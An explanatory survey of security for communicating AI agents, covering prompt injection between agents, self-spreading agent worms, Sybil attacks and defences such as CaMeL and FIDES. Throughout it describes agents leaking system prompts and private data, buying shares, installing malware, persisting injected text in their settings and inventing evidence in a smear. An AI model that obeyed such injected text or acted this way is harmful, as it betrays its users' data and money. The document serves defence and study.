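The researchers connected a financial assistant, which could look up a user's investments and buy shares, to a malicious research assistant. In the first demonstration, the user looked up their portfolio and then asked for news about the AI market. The research assistant responded with a series of harmless-looking clarification questions, and the financial assistant's answers gradually revealed its system instructions, a description of its tools and the user's whole earlier conversation. The financial assistant's log has 17 entries between the request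 for news and the final answer.

In the second demonstration, the user again asked only for news. Before supplying it, the research assistant sent extra "processing" requirements that led the financial assistant to buy 10 shares. The attacker had to know that the financial assistant had a tool for buying shares, which the first attack could have revealed.

Palo Alto Networks, which sells products against such attacks, had not seen this attack outside its own tests and reported no success rate. The demonstrations didn't break A2A's encryption or signatures. The messages were genuine and came from the agent the financial assistant had contacted. A signed card would have identified that agent correctly but would not have prevented the attack. Any protocol that lets agents hold a conversation has the same weakness. The researchers consider MCP servers less suited to the attack because these servers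 usually handle each call separately and don't run a model that could adapt.

### Attacks on sample A2A systems

*A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) measured success rates for six other attacks on A2A systems. Two are supply-chain manipulations, which exploit how a system chooses and admits agents. The other four exploit how it handles tasks and files. The researchers tested separate travel, healthcare and finance versions of the A2A project's official sample software, in which a host agent passes the user's requests to three remote agents. All of the agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They then added NeMo Guardrails, a filter from NVIDIA, and repeated four of the attacks.

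| Attack | Attacker | Effect | Success rate | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card spoofing | Publisher of a false card | The system picks a lookalike agent | 82–83% | Not tested |
| Capability cloaking | Remote agent | The agent behaves differently from its card | 100% | Not tested |
| Half-open task flooding | User | Many tasks wait for input and block others | 100% | 85–91% |
| Cycle overflow | User | Two agents keep sending work back to each other | 100% | 66–73% |
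| Agent-side request forgery | User | A remote agent opens a private internal address | 100% | 23–48% |
| Artifact-triggered script injection | Remote agent | A returned file contains a hidden script | 100% | 91–94% |

Capability cloaking and script injection matter most to the travel assistant, because a remote agent carries out both attacks. In the cloaking test, the malicious agent was told to invent all its data, inflate every number at least a hundredfold and add a banner stating that the data was fabricated. The system still never detected the attack. The system's score on ordinary tasks fell from 0.85 to 0.68 in travel, from 0.87 to 0.60 in healthcare and from 0.96 to 0.75 in finance.

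The 100% rates come from sample code with almost no safeguards, so a commercial product may do better. Some success criteria were also lenient. A script injection counted as successful once the file reached the client agent, whether or not a browser would have run the script. In the spoofing test, the system had to find one genuine card among ten near-copies, and random guessing would have failed about 90% of the time.

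The filter may have performed poorly partly because it sat between the user and the system, so it didn't check messages between the agents. Li and colleagues recommend telling the host agent to reject internal addresses and remove scripts from files. Ordinary code can enforce both rules, however persuasive a message is.

### Whether models obey other agents more readily

A model might refuse a harmful command from a person but carry it out for another agent. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested this by trying to make 18 models install malware. When a user gave the command directly, 17 models carried it out. When the researchers hid it in a document that the agent retrieved, 15 did. In the last test, one agent read the document and passed the command to a second agent that could operate the computer. All 18 models carried it out, including Llama 4, which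 had resisted in the first two tests.

These figures count models, not requests, and a model was classified as vulnerable if any of up to 18 attempts per test succeeded. Lupinacci and colleagues attribute the last result to trust between agents, but other conditions also differed. The second agent's only job was to carry out the first one's instructions. It also received the command without the persuasive text, which may have made the command look less suspicious. Both agents belonged to the same system, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would obey a stranger's agent as readily.

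In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) provide a partial comparison with newer models. They planted prompt injections in data that teams of agents had to process, and made 949 attempts per model. Without special defences, 36.1% of attempts succeeded against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, both of which Lupinacci and colleagues had also tested. The rate was 1.5% for Claude Fable 5 and zero for GPT-5.5.

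Newer models seem to resist known attacks much better, but these attacks used fixed text that didn't adapt to the model's replies. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating GPT-5.5's result as immunity, because a large public competition found successful attacks on every leading model it tested. Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks, which may have lowered its attack success rate. *TACT-Bench* (2026) tests newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, against an attacker that adapts during a conversation, but the attacker plays the agent's own user. It is still unclear how well current models resist a persistent attack from another party's agent, so the software around the model should limit what a successful manipulation can do.

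### Warnings, training and filters

The weakest defences try to make the model less likely to obey hostile text. A developer can warn the model in its prompt, mark outside text as untrusted, or repeat the user's task after that text. Model makers can also train a model to give less weight to instructions in outside text. These measures make attacks harder but don't guarantee protection. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which attackers bypassed a combination of two such training methods every time, and 12 other defences with similar ease.

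Filters check a message before the model acts on it. Palo Alto Networks recommends recording a conversation's purpose at the start and ending the conversation if the other agent strays from that purpose. This might have stopped the share purchase, which had nothing to do with a request for news. It would be less effective against the clarification questions, because each question can be on topic. A hostile agent can also keep rewording a message until it passes the filter.

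Another kind of filter removes tools instead of text. Before the agent reads anything from outside, the model picks the tools the task requires, and the software disables the rest. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, tested this with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks with planted injections. Successful attacks fell from 152 to 20. However, the travel assistant would still have its payment and messaging tools because it needs both to book a room.

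### Fixed message formats

A fixed format limits what the hotel's agent can say to the assistant. A choice among *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit and a choice among eight room types at most three. Neither can contain an instruction to send a passport scan. In ConVerse's travel tasks, fixed fields cut successful manipulation of GPT-5 from 55.3% to 1.1%.

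The protection is strong as long as ordinary code checks every value and no field accepts free text. A field for "special requests" would make prompt injection possible again. If the hotel's agent doesn't use the format, the assistant's side needs a model to convert the agent's messages. A hostile message can cause that model to enter a wrong price, but the field will still contain only a price. The format reduces the number of completed tasks mainly because the assistant misses any information without a field, such as the hotel's broken lift.

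### Planning before reading

Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL in 2025 for tasks that need free text. It separates the model that decides what to do from the model that reads outside content. Suppose the hotel's agent writes that a double room is available at €130 a night, but that to keep that price, the assistant must send the guest's passport scan and the rival hotels' offers to a new email address.

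Before any message arrives, a planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program. The program requests an offer from the hotel, extracts the price, dates and room type, stops if the price is above €150, and otherwise shows the offer to the user. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, then runs the program without further involvement from the planning model.

When the hotel's message arrives, the interpreter stores it in a variable that the planning model can't read. A second model, which has no tools, reads the message and returns the price, the dates and the room type. The demand for documents may fool this second model, but the model can only return values. The program has no step that opens the inbox or sends a scan, so the attack fails.

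The message is more dangerous if the user has already told the assistant to send the scan when the hotel asks for it. The program then contains a step that sends the scan, and that step may take the address from the hotel's message. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, CaMeL also tags each value with its source and permitted readers. Before the scan is sent, the interpreter compares the new address with the scan's permitted readers and blocks the step because the address isn't among them.

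CaMeL therefore guarantees that outside text can't add steps to the plan, though it can influence which of the existing steps run. For example, a false price above €150 would make the program stop. The guarantee depends on the interpreter being correct. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that the current interpreter can lose track of a value's origin when untrusted data affects the value only by determining which branch of the program runs.

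### How text regains trust between agents

CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent passes text to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents on GPT-5.2, each protected by CaMeL. A coordinating agent had to get job applicants' information from a database agent and have a notification agent send a summary to a colleague. The researchers planted in the database an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

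The first two agents kept to their plans. But the coordinating agent put the summary inside its written instruction to the notification agent, whose planning model treated the whole text as a request from its user. The model added a step that emailed the applicants' data to the attacker. The researchers call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it crosses from one agent to another.

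A proposed defence, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on what a tool returned, and the receiving agent's planning model can't read the data. On average across five models, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL.

The travel assistant's user could apply this to a team of their own agents but couldn't require the hotel to use it. Multi-CaMeL also assumes a hierarchy in which each agent takes instructions from one parent, while the assistant and the hotel's agent are equals. The assistant's software should therefore treat everything the hotel's agent sends as data, even messages that look like instructions from a colleague.

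### Tracking data by source and permitted reader

Information-flow control labels data by source and sensitivity, and uses code to enforce where data with each label may go. CaMeL's tags are one form of it. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, a more flexible system in which the planning model may read an outside message but then loses permission to take some actions.

Each piece of data has two labels. One marks it as trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and the other lists who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data *x* and *y*, the result is untrusted if either part was:

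T ⊔ U = U.

Only people who may read both parts may read the result:

readers(*x* and *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*).

For example, suppose the user and the hotel are both allowed to read the passport scan, but only the user is allowed to read rival hotels' offers. A message that contains both the scan and the offers can then go only to the user.

Before each important action, ordinary code checks these labels. It allows a payment only if the decision to pay came solely from trusted data. It allows data to be sent if the decision to send it came solely from trusted data, or if every recipient is allowed to read it.

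FIDES first stores the hotel's message in a variable, as CaMeL does. The planning model can have an isolated model answer a narrow question about the message, such as whether a room is free for €150 or less. If the planning model receives only the yes-or-no answer, the demand for documents never reaches it.

Some messages need a fuller reading. If the planning model opens this one, everything it decides afterwards counts as untrusted. If the message then tricks the model into trying to send the scan and the rival offers to the new address, the code blocks the action or asks the user, because the decision is untrusted and the new address isn't a permitted reader.

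However, if the user has already listed the hotel as a permitted reader and the hotel asks for the scan to be sent to its usual address, the code would send it, even if the hotel doesn't need it yet. The user should therefore add the hotel to the list only when the scan is due.

None of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded against FIDES with these checks, but 21 did without them, so hiding messages in variables wasn't enough. The guarantee covers direct transfers of data but not what a counterparty can infer from the assistant's behaviour. If the hotel offers €170, €160 and then €150, and the assistant accepts only the last, the hotel learns the user's limit to within €10. CaMeL and FIDES also treat tool descriptions as trusted, so a developer who copies a stranger's agent card into one gives that stranger a way to reach the planning model.

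### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues measured how many harmless AgentDojo tasks GPT-4o completed:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES completed more tasks than an ordinary agent with the same checks, except on travel tasks, where the rules allowed many of the necessary actions even after the agent had read untrusted text. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of these.

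*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an unprotected agent, but later tests on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks found a lower completion rate. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured an average drop of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and of 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average. Most failures occurred because the agent had to commit to a plan before it had seen the data. If the hotel replies that it has a room only from the second night, a program without a step for that case can't negotiate new dates.

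Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparisons with unprotected agents overstate how much defences reduce an agent's usefulness, because unprotected agents in real products often have to ask a person before each important action. They built Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planning model knows the rules and tries to avoid breaking them. With o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without asking anyone, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an ordinary agent that had to ask before every important action. This comparison is fair for agents that can spend money or send documents, but the unprotected completion rate is a better baseline for agents that only answer questions.

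Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a message. If the user does, the software treats the message's contents as trusted. If a colleague emails a list of ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But endorsing the hotel's message would be dangerous, because it would remove the protection against every instruction in it.

### False claims in the right format

None of these defences determines whether a statement is true. The hotel's agent can report one remaining room when it has twenty, or falsely enter "yes" in a field for whether the law requires a passport scan. Both answers fit the format, add no steps to the plan and carry the correct label, since they came from the hotel. Costa and colleagues report no successful attacks, but they don't count cases in which an attacker changed the text of an answer without changing the agent's actions or leaking data.

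A source label is still useful here because the software can use it to identify which claims to check elsewhere. Besides looking up the passport rule, the assistant can compare the price with other hotels' offers. It usually can't check how many rooms are left, so it shouldn't book sooner because of that claim.

### Confirmation outside the conversation

A person can stop a harmful action that has passed the automatic checks, but only if the approval request describes it accurately. If the assistant's model writes that request after reading the hotel's messages, the hotel can influence the wording. The user might see a request to approve "completing guest registration" when the action would send a passport scan to an unknown address.

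Palo Alto Networks recommends asking for the user's approval through a separate channel that the model can't influence, such as a fixed part of the app's screen or a push notification. The software pauses the action, and ordinary code fills in a template with the action's details. For the Lisbon booking, the template could show the file's name, the full email address and a note that the address came from the hotel's message. Kolluri and colleagues similarly suggest showing users where data came from and whether it is trusted. The code should then carry out exactly the action the user approved, so that a later message can't change the address.

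In the second smuggling demonstration, such a screen would have shown an order for 10 shares to a user who had asked only for news. It would have helped little in the first, where the assistant leaked data through ordinary replies that few systems would ask a user to approve. Reader labels suit that case better, because if the earlier conversation is labelled as readable only by the user, the software can block any reply that contains it.

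The user may also want to confirm a request with the hotel's staff, for example by phone. The number should come from an earlier booking or an independent directory, because an attacker could have put a false one in the message. The call can reveal that someone has hijacked the hotel's agent. If the hotel itself is dishonest, its staff can repeat the lie, so the user needs to check with someone the hotel doesn't control.

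## Containing false agreement and spread among many agents

The travel assistant can also ask agents that aren't involved in the booking. It could ask on a forum for travellers' assistants whether the Lisbon hotel really needs a passport scan before arrival, and it might get twenty matching answers. Those answers are useful as evidence only if they come from separate parties who each have their own grounds for them. A hostile message can also spread through the forum, because any assistant that reads it can pass it on.

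### Microsoft's attacks on a network of agents

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes deliberate attacks on a live internal platform with more than 100 agents, each acting for a human principal. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and variants of GPT-5. A timer activated each agent every few minutes, so they acted without waiting for a request. They posted in a forum, sent direct messages, arranged meetings and traded goods. They also voted on one another's contributions, and the platform withheld some tools from agents with low scores. It also enforced a 30-minute wait between posts and capped tool use.

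In one test, the attacker sent a single agent a message disguised as a relay game. It asked the agent to send back private data from its principal's wallet, choose another agent from the directory and forward the instructions. All six agents in the test group complied. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. By then it had triggered more than 100 model calls, which the victims' principals paid for.

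In another attack, the attacker smeared an agent without posting anything. The attacker got a reputable agent to warn the forum that the target was behaving suspiciously, then nudged a few others to upvote and comment. The warning drew 299 comments from 42 agents. The agent that posted the warning wrote 108 of them, and the other 41 averaged fewer than five each. Some agents invented evidence, such as a claim that the target had been "probing for access permissions". One agent objected that the thread was a witch hunt and received more downvotes than upvotes. Because agents with low scores lost their tools, a smear like this could restrict an innocent agent as well as embarrass its principal.

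In a third attack, the attacker registered three agents with official-sounding names. Each sent victims a differently worded message about the same invented audit and named the other two as auditors who could confirm it. One victim received all three messages within eight seconds and replied with the names of five agents it had exchanged messages with, a summary of each conversation, and timestamps. Another victim added the attacker's text to its own standing instructions. The victims tried to verify the request, but the attacker had supplied every contact they checked with.

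In the last attack, the attacker told an uninvolved agent that it was the victim's "onboarding buddy" and should ask about the victim's setup and report back. This go-between wrote its own friendly questionnaire. Over five messages, the victim disclosed its principal's disability accommodation, medical schedule, pharmacy and emergency contact, and the go-between passed them on. An identity check would not have helped the victim, because the go-between was a genuine agent with an honest principal, and its questions contained no trace of the attacker's message.

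Some agents resisted. One rejected the auditors because "a chorus is not a credential". Another began posting warnings about suspicious content, although its instructions contained only a general line about protecting private data. A third wrote a privacy manifesto that became a top post, and other agents later echoed its language when refusing attacks that had worked before. Caution can evidently spread through the same channels as an attack. It is unclear how much the manifesto contributed, because Microsoft Research reports no comparison with a similar network that lacked it.

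The study covers one company's internal platform, and the relay test involved only six agents. Microsoft Research writes that "many" agents complied with the false auditors but gives no rate. Some of the models were already old in April 2026, and newer ones may resist the attacks better. But the attacks worked on agents with weeks of history and ordinary safeguards, so they are better evidence than a simulation built for the purpose.

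### How far a message can spread

Suppose an attacker sends a message to one agent, and every agent that complies passes it to one new agent. If each complies with probability *p*, the average number that comply is

*p* + *p*² + *p*³ + … = *p* / (1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.9, the average is 9 agents. If the platform stops the message after three contacts, the average falls to 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729, or about 2.4.

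If each compliant agent instead passes the message to *k* new ones, it produces *kp* more compliant agents on average. The chain dies out by itself if *kp* is below 1, but if *kp* is above 1, the message tends to spread until few new agents remain.

| New agents each one contacts | Chance that an agent complies | Average number that comply, no limit | With a limit of three hops |
|---|---|---|---|
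| 1 | 0.9 | 9 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | Grows until few new agents remain | 5.4 |

A hop limit therefore matters most when agents comply readily and contact several others. Microsoft's relay test is consistent with a 0.9 probability that each agent complies, but doesn't establish it. Even if that probability were 0.6, six agents in a row would all comply about once in 21 attempts. The calculation also assumes that agents decide independently. If they all run on the same model, a message that fools one will probably fool most of the others, so an attack is more likely either to fail at once or to reach nearly every agent.

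Researchers had built self-spreading messages before. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) simulated towns of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs, with one agent infected at the start. The number of infected agents grew quickly, then levelled off as fewer healthy ones remained. The message reached every agent after about five turns in towns of 10 and about eleven in towns of 50. It included a line telling the model that rates the agents' memories to give the message the highest score. Without that line, the agents soon stopped recalling the message and the infection died out.

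In *AgentWorm* (first posted as *ClawWorm*), Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked unmodified copies of OpenClaw on an isolated network. Their message persuaded an agent to write it into the settings the agent reads at every start, so the infection survived restarts. A trial counted as successful only if the message persisted, triggered a harmful action after a restart and spread to the next agent. Of 2,250 trials across five models, 63% succeeded, with rates ranging from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5.

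When the infected agent recommended a malicious add-on from OpenClaw's marketplace, 82% of attempts succeeded, compared with 55% when it sent the instructions as text. Add-ons also spread further, averaging 4.8 hops out of a maximum of five, compared with 3.0 for text, because they were passed on as unchanged files. Each model reworded the text a little, which gradually turned orders into suggestions. Zhang and colleagues expect slower spread in practice because the test network had no human observers and no other traffic competing for the agents' attention.

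### Sybil attacks and majority votes

One attacker ran all three false auditors, which made this a Sybil attack. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic conditions.

An agent could test strangers itself by giving each one a task that consumes resources, such as a computing puzzle. But an attacker with 50 times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as 50 participants. The tests must also run simultaneously, or the attacker can take them one after another on the same machine.

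Alternatively, the agent could accept newcomers whom existing members vouch for. If *q* members must vouch for each newcomer, an attacker who gets *q* identities accepted can admit any number of others. The problem is worse if honest members test newcomers at different times. With 100 honest members and five required to vouch, even an attacker with minimal resources can pass the tests of a different group of five each time and gain 20 identities. The audit scam was a simple case of false vouching, since each auditor had two accomplices to confirm its story.

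A majority vote among agents faces the same difficulty. Engineers have long had protocols that let computers agree when some of them are faulty or lie. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, proved that with unsigned messages, *n* participants can tolerate *f* liars only if

*n* ≥ 3*f* + 1.

Reaching agreement despite one liar requires at least four participants. Suppose assistants A, B, C and D need to agree on whether a hotel is open. A tells the other three its answer, each of them repeats what it heard to the other two, and each then takes the majority of its three reports.

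| Liar | What the honest assistants have received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| D, who misquotes A | B and C each have "open", "open", "closed" | Both conclude "open", as A said |
| A, who tells B and D "open" but C "closed" | B, C and D each have "open", "open", "closed" | All three conclude "open" |

This fails with only three assistants. B hears "open" from A, while C reports that A said "closed", and B can't tell which of them lied. Digital signatures would help by preventing C from misquoting A. According to Lamport's note on *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, agreement with signatures requires 2*f* + 1 participants.

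The protocol makes the honest participants agree on one answer, but that answer may be false. If A tells everyone that a closed hotel is open, the others will agree that it is. Lamport and colleagues recommend using several separate sources for any important input, which helps only if the sources really are separate.

The bound also assumes that every participant knows who sent each message and that the number of liars stays below a known limit. Attackers can break the second assumption when identities are easy to create. With *h* honest agents and *f* liars, the condition *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1 becomes *h* ≥ 2*f* + 1, so ten honest agents can tolerate at most four liars. On a site with unchecked registration, such as Moltbook, an attacker could add a fifth with almost no effort.

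### Honest agents that make the same mistake

Even without a Sybil attack, a vote among language-model agents can be far less reliable than the number of voters suggests. The classical protocols work well when machines fail for unrelated reasons, but ten agents built on one model share its weaknesses, so a single persuasive message could make all ten faulty.

Different models help less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If the errors of *k* judges have an average correlation of φ, their votes carry as much information as

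*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent votes. The measured correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, no number of extra judges could raise the figure above about 2.6.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the questions, while the best single model scored 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, but if their errors had been independent, this would be expected on fewer than one. The questions came from a collection built to study human disagreement, so some of the "errors" are debatable. However, Kohli found that shared difficulty explained only a small part of the gap, and the panel also had about two effective votes on a different task, choosing the better of two answers.

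Better models may not prevent false agreement. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed with each other more often when both were wrong.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate of false agreement is

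*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Two models that each accept 20% of false claims would both accept 4% of them if their errors were independent. At a correlation of 0.36, the average Gorbett and colleagues found within a model family, they would both accept 9.8%. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation to 0.26, which would still leave 8.2% in this example.

Their measurements on 15 open-weight models showed even less benefit. With one method of reading judgements from the models' internal activity, the false agreement rate was 9.8% within model families and 8.9% across them. With another method, the rates were 8.4% and 8.9%. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so choosing accurate models matters more than choosing models from different makers. Someone who has two agents check the hotel's claims should therefore not treat their answers as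 independent just because different companies trained the agents.

### Who can run the defences

Microsoft Research recommends several safeguards against spread and false agreement but didn't test them. Most need an operator with power over more than one principal's agents. Company networks and commercial platforms have one, but two assistants that meet on the open internet don't.

| Defence | Who has to run it | On the open internet |
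|---|---|---|
| Hop limits | The platform that carries the messages | Each agent's software can keep a count, but a hostile agent can reset it |
| Rate limits | The platform, or each principal for their own agent | Principals can cap their own agents, but nobody caps the attacker's |
| Quarantine | The platform | Principals can disconnect their own agents and block others |
| Costly identities | Whoever admits new members | Each agent can demand a payment or puzzle, which also deters honest strangers |
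| Vouched identities | An issuer that checks people or companies | They work only between parties that accept the same issuer |
| Independence checks | Whoever relies on the answers, with ownership data from the platform | The agent can choose its own sources but has no reliable list of who owns them |
| Provenance records | The platform for messages, and each author for evidence | Each side has only its own part of the trail |

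*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that four changes to the architecture of a six-agent test system cut the success rate of injection attacks from 31.2% to 4.2%. Such changes require central control, which a traveller doesn't have over a hotel's agent or a stranger's assistant.

### Hop limits, rate limits and quarantine

A platform can limit hops by attaching a counter to each message, lowering it whenever an agent forwards the message, and stopping delivery at zero. In Microsoft's relay test, a limit of three would have protected half of the six agents. It would not have stopped the go-between, which wrote a new message with a new counter. The platform could treat everything an agent sends after reading a message as a continuation of that message, but it would then also block legitimate work. For example, a booking may already need three hops to go from the assistant to a booking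 service, then to the hotel, and then to a payment provider.

Rate limits work even when an agent rewrites the message. Microsoft's platform had rate limits, but they stopped the relay only after all six agents had disclosed data. The 30-minute wait between posts also didn't prevent 299 comments. A cap on how many new agents one agent may contact in an hour would be better targeted, because it directly lowers *k*. The cap could be low, since most assistants need to contact only a few new agents for one trip.

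Quarantine removes agents that have already complied. The operator suspends them, holds back their messages and restores their settings. Zhang and colleagues' projections show how much this needs help from rate limits. Suppose each infected agent contacts *k* others per round, each contact succeeds with probability *p*, and the operator cleans a share *c* of the infected agents. At the start, one infected agent becomes 1 + *kp*, and a share 1 − *c* of these stay infected. The outbreak therefore grows if

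(1 + *kp*)(1 − *c*) > 1.

At the five models' average success rate of 63%, and with half of the infected agents cleaned each round, the number of infected agents would at first multiply by 2.1 per round if each agent had five contacts per round, and by 1.1 if it had two. With one contact, the factor would be 0.8 and the outbreak would die out. With five contacts, 37% to 58% of agents would stay infected despite the cleaning, depending on the model, because cleaned agents can catch the message again. These figures are projections, not observations, and they assume that every agent has the same number of contacts.

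The operator also has to identify the right agents to quarantine. If complaints from other agents trigger a quarantine, a smear like the one on Microsoft's platform could get an innocent agent suspended. Repeated copies of the same instruction are a safer basis for quarantine, although reworded copies may escape notice.

Zhang and colleagues found one control that needs no platform, OpenClaw's sandbox. It runs an agent's tools in a closed environment that discards file changes at the end of each session. With the sandbox on, the message could not persist in the agent's settings, and no attack succeeded. Blocking only the agent's system commands stopped the harmful action, but the agent kept infecting others. Written warnings in the agent's instructions reduced the attack success rate from 65% to 37% at best.

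The researchers searched GitHub for OpenClaw configuration files and found 50 from users' backups and active deployments. None had the sandbox switched on. Users who publish their settings may not be typical, but the result is a good argument for making the sandbox the default. The sandbox would probably not have stopped Microsoft's relay message, which contained an instruction to forward it at once and didn't need to survive a restart.

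### Costly and vouched identities

A forum can make Sybil attacks more expensive by charging for each identity. At €20 each, the three auditors would have cost the attacker €60, which is a serious obstacle to a spammer but not to someone after medical records or payment details. A deposit that the forum keeps only after proven abuse is easier on honest members than a fee, but someone has to judge the abuse. Requiring a computing puzzle for each new identity avoids that judgement, but it favours attackers with powerful hardware over an assistant on a phone.

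Identities vouched for by an issuer are stronger because the issuer can check that each one belongs to a different person or company. Douceur saw no practical alternative to them for large networks. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* sorted 90 papers on the problem, and about half either proposed certification or offered no solution.

Valid credentials don't prevent false agreement if one owner can obtain many of them. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes a Sybil swarm in which every identity is valid. A forum therefore has to count owners instead of agents. An identity registry such as SAGA, which links each agent to a verified user, could supply the data for this. The forum could then give each user one vote, however many agents that user runs. This requires users to reveal their identity at least to the registry, and it doesn't prevent several real people from working together.

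Reputation scores need this protection too, because a score based on votes is only as reliable as the count of voters. Even with an accurate count, reputation is a weak basis for believing a particular claim. In the Microsoft smear case, the attacker used the good reputation of an agent whose principal had neither written nor approved the post. Scores are more useful for deciding how freely an agent may contact strangers. For example, a new or poorly rated agent could start with one contact an hour and earn more over time.

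### Independence checks and provenance records

Once the forum knows that twenty answers come from twenty different owners, they may still all derive from one false blog post. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, defines an extra report as worthless in this sense if it adds no information about the truth beyond the reports already received. He writes the condition as

*I*(Θ; *Z* | *R*) = 0,

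where Θ is the unknown truth, *Z* the new report, *R* the earlier reports and *I* the information that *Z* adds. He proves that the content of reports can't in general reveal whether they are independent. Two honest witnesses may use nearly the same words, while one source can produce twenty very different texts.

Bara tested this with more than 20,000 calls to a language model that read invented documents. A simple method combined the reports as if each were independent and calculated a range for the true value. With one report, the range contained the true value 94% of the time. With 32 reports on the same evidence, it did so only 26% of the time, because each repetition narrowed the range without adding evidence. Spreading the reports over more independent sources removed the problem.

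Filtering out similar reports is no substitute for knowing their sources. In another of Bara's experiments, a filter grouped reports by similarity to estimate the number of sources. Changing how the reports presented their content shifted the estimate by 1.4 on average, while a fourfold change in the true number of sources shifted it by only 0.04.

An agent should therefore ask for the evidence behind each answer. Someone who says that the hotel accepted them without a passport scan could attach a signed booking record. Someone who cites the law could link to it, and ten answers with the same link would count as one source. This shows where the evidence came from, but the agent still has to judge how reliable it is. Asking other agents to confirm the source helps only if the agent chooses them itself, since a Sybil attacker would recommend identities it controls.

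Checking for contradictions can expose some errors that models share, even when the right answer is unknown. Gorbett and colleagues gave two models a claim and its opposite separately. If both models accepted both statements, each had to be wrong about one of them. With a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, the check exposed between 30% and 78% of shared errors in their text answers. It misses errors where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one. It also does little against a Sybil attacker, who can easily make all the fake agents answer consistently.

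A provenance record would show which agent's request led to which later message, which could expose both the go-between and the attacker behind the smear. The platform has to keep this record because neither the victim nor the go-between's principal knows the whole path. On the open internet, each agent could attach signed references to the messages that prompted its request, but a hostile agent can leave them out. Operators also need these records to investigate incidents, but keeping them lets operators see everyone's private contacts.

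A simple origin label is easier to add but gives weaker protection. Lee and Tiwari put the sending agent's name in front of every message so that the receiving model could tell it from a user's instruction. The label alone lowered the attack success rate by only 5%. Combining it with special symbols that marked the text as coming from an agent stopped all of their attacks, but they wrote those attacks by hand and warn that automatically generated ones may get through.

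The travel assistant's user can apply some of these measures without an operator. The assistant's software can treat all forum answers as one unverified source, refuse requests to recruit or question other agents, and limit how many strangers it contacts for the trip. These measures would have kept it out of Microsoft's relay and stopped it from acting as a go-between. An attacker could still get a friend's well-meaning assistant to ask about the trip, so the software should apply the same disclosure rules to familiar agents as to strangers.

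## Working on joint tasks without handing over the data

Some tasks need private data from both sides. Two assistants arranging a call must compare their users' calendars. A traveller and a hotel may want to know, before they bargain, whether the most the traveller will pay is at least the minimum the hotel will accept. Two companies may want to count the customers they have in common without exchanging lists. Generalising the data first reduces what each side learns, but the agents still have to share some information.

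*CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much agents reveal when they agree on meeting times in plain language. In each task, five agents with private calendars of 16 slots scheduled five meetings, each with three participants. After every round, the researchers asked each agent what it believed about the others' calendars and counted the changes that brought those beliefs closer to the truth. Much of what agents say about their calendars evidently does not help to settle the meeting. When moving any appointment carried the same penalty, DeepSeek V4 Pro revealed almost twice as much as Qwen 3.6 Plus but scheduled fewer of its meetings (89.6% compared with 93.3%).

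The agents can avoid that conversation by using cryptography to compute the answer jointly, or by giving their data to a program on hardware that neither side can see inside.

### Adding numbers that nobody reveals

Secure multi-party computation uses cryptography to let several parties compute a result from their private inputs while revealing only the result. One of its simplest forms is additive secret sharing. Suppose three friends want to rent a flat together, and their assistants A, B and C need to calculate the group's total budget without revealing any friend's individual budget to the other assistants.

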